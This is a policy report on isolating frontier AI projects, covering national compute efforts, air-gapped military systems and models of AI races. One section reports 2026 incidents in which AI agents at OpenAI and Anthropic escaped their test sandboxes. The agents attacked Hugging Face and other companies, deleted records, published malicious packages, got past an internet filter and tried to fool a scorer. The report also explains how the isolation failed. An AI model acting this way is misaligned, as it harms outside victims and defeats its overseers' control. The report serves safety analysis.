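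The Shenzhen report makes the lack of a confirmed AGI project less reassuring. So does a little arithmetic. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, a training run of 10^26 operations would need:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips

Several Chinese companies could plausibly assemble that many, so a training run five times larger than that of any published Chinese model could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre. A project on the scale Berg and Ho imagined would be far harder to hide. The public evidence therefore fits state support for many competing developers better than it fits a single sealed programme, but it can rule out a sealed programme only if that programme is very large.

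### Shared research in Europe

European governments have spent more effort on sharing AI computing than on closing it off. Many proposals are named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where more than 20 member states pay for machines that none of them would build alone. CERN publishes its results, so a "CERN for AI" that did the same would be nearly the opposite of a secret Manhattan Project.

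In January 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed an institution to develop frontier AI models, which would spend €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. The next month, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" and compared them to CERN. The Commission wants four or five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, so that companies and scientists can train very large models. EU governments approved the legal basis for them in January 2026, before any had been built.

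Europe's existing projects are smaller, and most do not aim to build frontier AI. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, serves climate scientists and physicists as well as AI developers. RAISE, an EU research network that began as a €107 million pilot in November 2025, supports the use of AI in science. OpenEuroLLM, with a budget of about €37 million, is developing open language models for European languages.

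Switzerland's technical universities and national computing centre released a public model, Apertus, in September 2025, along with the code and a description of the data used to train it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third as many as GPT-4's.

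All these projects have some form of border barrier, because public bodies in Europe own the machines or decide who may use them. They have no network barrier, since their users log in from universities and offices across the continent. A closed version would have to risk either losing members or leaking secrets. Each government that paid for the machines would expect access for its own experts, and the others would have to trust its vetting, as Groves trusted Britain's word about Fuchs, who turned out to be a Soviet spy.

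### Disconnected military systems in Europe

France has the clearest European example of a network barrier around AI. In October 2024 its defence ministry chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French company Orange to build a classified supercomputer for military AI at Mont-Valérien, a fort outside Paris. The ministry said the machine, called Asgard, would have no internet connection and that only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it. Military programmers can use it to train models on secret sonar recordings or satellite images, which they could not send to a commercial cloud.

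Asgard is therefore used to train models as well as run them, but training a system to recognise submarines takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. The ministry has turned to industry for general language models. In January 2026 it announced an agreement that gives the armed forces access to models from Mistral, which they can run on infrastructure under French control.

Germany and NATO have bought isolated cloud systems from Google. In May 2025 BWI, the company that runs the German armed forces' computers, ordered two separate systems with no outside connection, for delivery by the end of 2027. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency signed a contract for a similar system to serve a training and analysis centre in Poland. Google's product works without any link to the company, so Google cannot read the customer's files or disconnect the system remotely.

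These purchases show that a system can be kept off the internet and still depend on foreign suppliers. The German cloud will have no internet connection, but an American company designed it and will supply its updates. If the US government banned those updates, the machines would keep working while their software slowly went out of date. France also depends on foreign suppliers, since an American firm helped build Asgard, but it has a domestic supplier of language models in Mistral.

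None of the three aims to train a frontier model, but they can run one because Google has sold a version of Gemini for disconnected sites since August 2025. The air gap protects the army from its supplier. Google does not control the building where the model runs, so it relies on confidential computing in the chip to keep the army from getting the weights.

### Iran's network and its AI platform

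Iran has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic system that can keep Iranian banks, messaging services and official websites working when the state cuts international links. The government cut most international access in June 2025, during its war with Israel, and said it was preventing cyberattacks. It did so again in January 2026, during mass protests, and at the end of February, when war with the United States and Israel began.

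In March 2025, Hossein Afshin, Iran's vice-president for science, presented a prototype of a national AI platform. He said it would run on domestic infrastructure and keep working if the internet went down. An Iranian doctor or programmer could then use an AI assistant during a shutdown, when American and Chinese services would be out of reach.

Iran's plan is the most literal case of disconnected AI. It is meant to keep a service running when the country is cut off from the global internet, whereas Aschenbrenner and others propose closed projects to stop a valuable model from getting out. Iran's domestic network is also not air-gapped, because the state has left its gateways to the outside open for selected officials, companies and journalists. A spy could use one of those connections, or carry a flash drive, as someone probably did at Natanz.

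Most of the evidence for Iran's platform comes from official announcements of a prototype. There appears to be no independent test of how well it worked during the 2026 shutdowns or how many people could use it. American sanctions prevent Iran from buying advanced chips legally, so the country would struggle to train a large model from scratch. It could avoid most of that work by adapting an open-weight model, which it could download with even a few hours of access to the global internet.

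### Whether states with less computing power can afford isolation

Most governments could run an already trained model behind an air gap. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes if each is stored in 4 bits. Two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the model and the data it processes while running. They could serve only a limited number of analysts at once, but a ministry could buy more servers as demand grew. It would spend more on guards, technicians with security clearances and staff to inspect each update than on the servers.

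Training is far more expensive. If JUPITER did nothing else for 100 days, then under Berg and Ho's assumptions of 40 per cent use and a number format that doubles the chips' speed, it could perform:

24,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations

That is less than half of what the largest known model had used by July 2025, and less than a thousandth of Berg and Ho's American project. Europe could train a model well beyond GPT-4, but doing so would shut every other user out of its best public machine for more than three months. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, could reach about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

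Isolation makes a shortage of chips worse. A connected state can rent computing capacity abroad in busy months, sell its spare capacity in quiet ones, and share the cost of a training run with allies. An isolated site has to own enough chips for its busiest day, even though some will sit idle on other days.

The United Arab Emirates has the money to build large data centres, but the chips come from American companies and need American licences. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced in May 2025 that they would build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, slightly larger than Colossus 2. When the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced chips to G42 that November, it attached security and reporting conditions. Washington has much of the say over who may use the machines. After Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, the UAE's government also had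 to worry about protecting data centres from air attack.

India has chosen to share computing power through its national AI programme, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years and offers companies and universities subsidised use of more than 38,000 AI chips. In February 2026 Sarvam, a start-up that the programme supports, presented a 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages and later published the weights. If India had reserved the same chips for one secret laboratory, it would still have been far behind the leaders, and its start-ups would have lost their cheapest source of computing.

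A state in that position also has less to hide, because most of its methods are already public and a rival with better models has little reason to steal its weights. The state has better reasons to isolate secret data and to keep essential services running through an embargo or a cut cable, and it can do both with a finished model. Isolating the training as well would make sense mainly for a state already close to the frontier. China is the only state described here that is that close, and it has so far let its companies publish many of their best weights.

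| Country or body | Barrier | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: exit rules | People | Stop illegal transfers of technology | Published order, in force since September 2026 |
| China: travel approval | People | Keep leading AI staff and their knowledge at home | Unnamed sources in The Straits Times and The Business Times |
| China: export list | Knowledge and border | Control transfers of large models and training methods | Official draft; registration already in force |
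| China: chips | Border | Reduce dependence on American suppliers | Regulator's summons of Nvidia; unnamed sources on state-funded sites |
| EU: gigafactories | Border | Let European companies and scientists train frontier models | Official plan and legal basis |
| France: Asgard | Network and people | Train and run military AI on secret data | Defence ministry announcements |
| Germany and NATO: Google clouds | Network | Process military data out of the supplier's reach | Announced contracts |
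| Iran: AI platform | Network, during shutdowns | Keep AI services running without international links | Official announcement of a prototype |
| UAE: Abu Dhabi data centre | Border, partly under US control | Host frontier-scale computing | Company announcements; US licence conditions |
| India: national AI programme | Border | Give domestic developers cheap computing | Official programme; published models |

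## Incidents in which AI systems left their test environments

In 2026, AI systems broke into outside organisations' computers from test environments that their developers believed had no internet connection. No spy or saboteur caused these breaches, so they are evidence that an organisation can lose isolation by accident. The systems were AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by running commands on a computer. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer whose software limits what the agent can reach.

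### The separation OpenAI intended

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. An agent receives a known flaw in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI switched off the safeguards it applies to public models to measure the tested models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to contain them.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, the agents had no direct internet connection and were supposed to work separately. They could install software packages from Artifactory, a store that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Many agents shared this store, and it could reach the internet to fetch packages. Keeping the agents offline and separate therefore depended on the store doing nothing for them except supplying software.

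### Warnings from May to early July

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note in a shared store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a later security incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

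On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were exchanging messages through the store, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the route it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within two days of the rebuilt store coming online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

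### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents set up a new message board on 8 July. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-hosting website Hugging Face.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's production servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of them, obtained passwords and keys for other internal systems, and copied four private code repositories. They had also used an account at a third company, which OpenAI does not name, and taken over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

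Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

Unsolvable tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

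(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, but Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. The agents could already work out the correct flags, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

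Many agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but carried on. Of 533 agents that were using the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, though a few refused.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself within days. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that it had told law enforcement and that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

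OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's own research network. This was eight days after agents first entered Hugging Face's servers and 54 days after they first reached the internet through OpenAI's package store. Later that day, the agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines on the research network. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack on its servers, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

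OpenAI investigated with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. It also invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI tools that they say were often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

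Their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The account is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company, but no independent investigator has confirmed that it is complete.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in an environment built by Irregular, an AI security company. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But a mistake in the setup had left the connection open without either company knowing, so Claude did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet.

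Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later added a fourth, from January. All four involved the same contractor.

| Model | Effect outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Carried on after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
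| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the first three by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three victims had detected nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

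The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the January breach in August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the four breaches would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

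### Later cases

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The incident was therefore not a failure of isolation, although the model did exceed its instructions.

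OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, after it had begun strengthening its research network. Press Trust of India, citing the company, reported that an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by 25 September, so it discovered the failure within five days. The known effects outside the company were far smaller than in July. Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications followed in October.

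These incidents may be a small part of the total. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. That count covers many kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents, so it does not show how often isolation fails.

### Why isolation failed

The known causes fall into five groups, and some cases belong to more than one:

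- **An unknown connection.** Irregular's test machines could reach the internet although everyone involved thought they could not.
- **A contractor's error that the client did not catch.** Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says that both companies could have checked the connection before testing and monitored the logs more closely.
- **A shared service that crossed the barrier.** OpenAI's package store could reach both the agents and the internet, so flaws in the store became openings in the sandboxes.
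- **A weak filter.** On 20 September OpenAI's restrictions left a route to an outside service.
- **Agents acting beyond their instructions.** OpenAI's agents attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task, and some of Anthropic's models continued despite signs that their targets were real.

Better-behaved models would have made the first four faults less damaging, but developers cannot yet rely on models to behave well. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Closing the connection would have prevented the damage outside the test environments, whatever the models did.

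The developers' reliance on isolation also made the breaches worse. Both companies had removed their usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, which was safe only if the isolation held. OpenAI had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

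### What a national project can learn

None of these environments was physically separate from the internet, so the incidents do not show that an air gap would fail. They give some support to air gaps, because software cannot create a missing physical connection. Once OpenAI's agents had administrator rights, they could change cloud settings and open new paths between the company's research machines and the internet.

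An air gap would have protected Hugging Face but not OpenAI's research network. The agents could still have exchanged messages through the package store, taken control of it and moved to other machines. A sealed national facility would also need an internal supply of software, and its machines might hold model weights and military data. The SL5 Standard's separate weight enclaves would help, provided no shared service gave agents a route into them.

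A project also has to check that its systems are actually isolated. A technician might leave a maintenance link connected, or a contractor might install equipment that the plans do not show. Even physical separation depends on what people do each day, as shown by the removable drives that carried Agent.btz and Stuxnet. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that each task has a solution.

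Repeated checks matter because a rare failure becomes likely over many runs. Anthropic's first search found six runs that attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one such run in 100,000 would be:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^100,000 ≈ 99 per cent

The figure is only a rough guide. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, and counting them as one event lowers the chance to about 88 per cent. The rate would also be lower if every connection were closed, and might be higher with more capable models.

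### Whether secrecy would slow discovery

Outsiders helped to expose or explain most of these breaches. OpenAI's own tools issued an alert on 19 July, but comparing notes with Hugging Face helped the company identify the victim within a day. OpenAI's public disclosure then prompted Anthropic's search. In a letter to Anthropic, Representative Greg Casar's office wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

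A secret project would lose much of this help. A victim could not contact a laboratory it did not know existed, and the laboratory could not ask about an attack without revealing itself. Other developers would not learn that they should check their own tests. But victims do not reliably raise the alarm, as Anthropic's cases show. If a site had no outside connection, an accident there would have no outside victims to report it, and the site would depend entirely on its own monitoring.

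Secrecy within a project could do as much harm. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what it meant. In a compartmentalised project, the first team might not be allowed to tell the second. Managers would need a safety office that could receive warnings from every compartment.

Secrecy could also leave a mistaken first explanation uncorrected. Anthropic revised its account after a longer investigation, and Wijk and colleagues substantially revised theirs after OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. A government could get similar scrutiny from outside investigators with security clearances, and could give them powers METR lacked, such as choosing which dates to examine and whether to judge the response.

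Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A legal right of access for investigators would ease that worry. Officials would need to grant it before the first accident, because a secret project whose AI had just broken into someone else's network would have strong reason to tell as few people as possible.

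## How competition wears isolation down: models and observed behaviour

Air gaps, vetting and code reviews slow research, and a rival that skips them may catch up. A project's leaders may therefore choose to give up isolation even if no theft or accident has breached it. Several researchers have modelled mathematically how competitors would respond to this pressure under stated assumptions, and the conduct of AI companies in 2026 offers a partial test of their models.

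### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a contest between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

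A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which gives it (1 − e) × s on average.
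- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it about s − D.

The follower holds back as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of D ÷ e, or 1 if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

When enmity (e) is 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If a theft cuts its lead to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 90 per cent. This happens even if the thief does nothing reckless, because the leader cuts its own precautions to stay in front. Enmity matters as much as the lead. With e = 0.5, the same theft cuts safety from 1 to 0.2, but with e = 0.1 the leader can keep every precaution even after the theft.

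An air gap protects the lead against theft but also shrinks it by slowing the work. Suppose that e = 1 and that isolation would cut a lead of 0.5 to 0.3, whereas a theft would cut it to 0.1. If p is the chance of a theft without isolation, the average safety level without isolation is:

0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.5 − 0.4p

This is lower than 0.3 only if p is above 50 per cent, so isolation makes the race safer only if theft would otherwise be more likely than not. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a real lead and precautions on the same scale. But the calculation shows that the case for isolation depends on how much it delays the project as well as how likely theft is.

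### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to two teams. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means ability matters more than willingness to take risks.

| μ | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any ability, even its own | Risk if each team knows only its own ability | Risk if every ability is public |
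|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, the danger increases as the teams know more. A team that knows only its own ability takes the greatest risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When abilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. As the range of abilities widens, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do. In the last row, public knowledge is instead safer than private knowledge, because ability matters little and enmity is moderate.

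On this model, a state in a bitter race that depends mainly on ability should hide its progress. Espionage would then increase the danger, because a spy who steals methods both shrinks the lead and learns how small it is. In the safest case, teams don't know even their own abilities, but no security officer can arrange that. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they would need for an agreement.

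Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) focus mainly on agreement in a later RAND model, presented in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They object that the earlier model ignores why countries invest in AI. In their game, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risks. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both speed up, and neither can slow down alone without ending up worse off. Cooperation becomes more stable when both expect the dangers to outweigh that advantage.

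Abraham and colleagues therefore want coordination to start from a shared understanding of the risks. A sealed project could prevent that understanding. If its staff found that a training method produced dangerous models and kept the finding secret, a rival would have no reason to slow down and might adopt the same method.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

The 2013 model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their version, a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance, meaning ability minus safety, and on a number m that measures how decisive the lead is:

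chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety in the public case approaches the older model's value of D ÷ e.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety brings a larger gain in the chance of winning. They also found that public knowledge of abilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In an example with high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness (m) rises above 6. When states can see that they are far apart in ability, the weaker one has little reason to gamble, but when they can see that they are close, both have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. In a highly decisive race, the added danger when states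 are close outweighs the benefit when they are far apart.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building faster. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it might have held back if Khrushchev had been able to prove his claim.

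Their example of successful secrecy is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without publicly testing one. Rivals did not know how far behind they were and did not race to catch up. By contrast, the Soviet Union revealed its progress when it launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The United States sped up its own delayed programme and reached orbit four months later.

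The examples fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. South Africa's neighbours had many other reasons not to build a bomb. Nobody can measure m for a past race, so a historian could explain almost any outcome by choosing a value of m to fit it.

The two models lead to the same conclusion only for close and highly decisive races, in which a state considering a secret AI project is safer hiding its progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and states can see how to improve it. AI fits that description if larger training runs bring predictable gains, but less well if the next advance depends on a surprising idea. A state with a wide lead may do better to prove it, but a convincing demonstration could give away methods, and a boast without proof could provoke the rival,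 as Khrushchev's did.

Both models start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. But the attack on Hugging Face came from tests that included an unreleased model, so a developer can do harm long before it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's precautions matter. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is total and neither side knows its own or its rival's abilities, each chooses half as much safety as in the original race, unless that race was mild enough for full safety. Each side chooses less safety because its own caution slows it down just as much as before but now determines only half of the overall safety.

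Theft could also lead a second state to take such risks sooner. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology until it catches up. Stolen weights might let it catch up overnight. *The IAEA Solution* instead proposes a trade in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. A closed project could take part only if its government decided in advance which discoveries it would share.

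### Falling costs

Even perfect isolation cannot stop others from making the same discoveries. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after one developer demonstrates a new capability. Better chips and methods make the capability cheaper to reproduce, and knowledge of how to do it spreads. Each actor acquires the capability once it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, more actors want it than a government is willing to allow, so the government has to monitor or stop a growing number of them. This may eventually take more work than the government can sustain.

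Suppose, for illustration, that a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce and the cost halves every eight months, the past rate for the computation that language models need. After four years it would cost about $16 million, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford. An export control that doubled the cost would delay each of them by eight months. A control that multiplied the cost by ten would delay them by about 27 months:

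8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27

Sytsma concludes that such controls gain limited time and can weaken even if the policy never changes. Governments can extend that time with forms of enforcement whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. He wants governments to use the time to secure the other things a person needs to cause harm with an AI capability. For example, a model might explain how to make a pathogen, but the user would still need a laboratory and suitable materials, which governments may be able to control after the model has spread.

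Isolation matters most at the start of this process. It blocks theft, by far the cheapest way to get a capability, but it does not stop the cost of independent development from falling. The framework is deliberately simple and does not predict when any particular control will fail. That depends on how fast costs fall for the particular capability, and the average rate for language models may be a poor guide.

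### A fictional theft

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which theft could intensify a race. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its model Agent-1 to make its algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. China's leading company is about six months behind, so the Chinese government merges its best researchers into a closed project beside a nuclear power plant, with secure housing on site. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights but think they may get only one chance, so they have to decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model and risk facing stronger defences.

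*Introducing AI 2027* summarises a scenario in which China steals the leading American model, stays nearly level and enters an arms race. Stolen weights are especially valuable in this scenario because they improve the thief's research as well as its products. With Agent-1, OpenBrain does nine months of algorithmic research in six months. A rival working at the old pace would fall three months further behind in that time, but a stolen copy might let it keep up.

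Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the events in the scenario, so it is not evidence that those events will happen. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they also call much of the result guesswork. As of early October 2026, nobody appeared to have publicly confirmed either a theft or a Chinese project of this kind. The scenario does suggest that the temptation to steal weights could be strongest when AI starts to accelerate AI research, which is also when the SL5 Task Force expects isolation to be most worthwhile.

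### How long a lead lasts

The models treat the lead as a single number. The best available measures of it compare the scores of released AI models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

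Comparisons between individual models are less precise than the average. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the likely range for Kimi K2.6 is about 148 to 159, so it might have been level with the best closed models or much further behind.

Other measures suggest a longer lag. Open models trail by about seven months on a test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which asks models to interpret photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. If the same correction applied to Epoch's average, open models would be nearly eight months behind. The analysis also cautions that testers often run open models through outside services, which may make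 the models perform worse and so overstate the gap.

Closed developers are much closer to one another than to open models. In Epoch's data, the best models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released by late April 2026 scored 159.4, 156.6 and 156.2. A company that isolated its research would therefore have to worry about rivals only a few points behind, as well as open models four months behind.

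How long the lead would last depends on how much isolation slows each side. If it made the leader 20 per cent slower and left followers unaffected, a four-month lead would last 20 months (4 ÷ 0.2). But a follower that relies on leaks and distillation would slow down too. If it lost 30 per cent of its speed while the leader lost 20 per cent, the lead would grow. Nobody has measured either effect. The available figures also compare only released models, so a laboratory that kept its best model private could already have a much longer lead than outsiders know.

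Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI are too brief to justify giving up safety. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Scores on some tests converge because the best models approach full marks, so the gap in ability may have narrowed less. If he is right, the case for isolation is also weaker, because a model that rivals will match in a few months does not justify spending years building an isolated facility. The builders would have to expect later models to be worth protecting for longer.

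### The six-month switch

Companies face this problem before they have built anything. An isolated laboratory works more slowly, cannot easily sell its best model and loses researchers who want to publish or live normally. Outsiders also find its models harder to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument by supporters of racing that safety research advances mainly when researchers can work with more capable systems. If so, isolation may protect the time available for safety work but reduce the number of people who can do it.

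The SL5 Task Force says in its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that it designed its plan with competitive pressure and the need to keep innovating quickly in mind. Under the plan, a company can keep the option of switching to full protection within six months and put off most of the inconvenience until the danger is clearer. This may be the only version that competing companies would accept.

The weakness is that the switch would take six months, which is longer than the four-month lag. By the time it was complete, open models might have matched whatever the company had when it decided to act. Moving people and code behind the barrier would also reduce the company's lead. If the move halved the pace of research for six months, the company would lose three months of progress. A company only a few weeks ahead of its nearest competitor would be tempted to put off the switch until after one more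 release, and so would the competitor.

A government could weaken that temptation by ordering every leading company to switch at once. None would then lose ground to another American company, though all could lose ground to foreign ones. The plan does not depend on such an order, and the Task Force has no power to issue one.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The clearest example of competition weakening a safety promise is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous models. The policy once committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and the AI policy publication Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company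 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to what the formula D ÷ e predicts. Only a company with a large lead can stop without falling behind, so the others keep going. The new rule may also be more honest than the old one, since a promise protects nobody if the company would break it under pressure. But the new rule makes safety depend on events outside the company's control. If a rival stole Anthropic's methods and caught up, Anthropic would have less reason to pause just when a second developer had the same dangerous capability.

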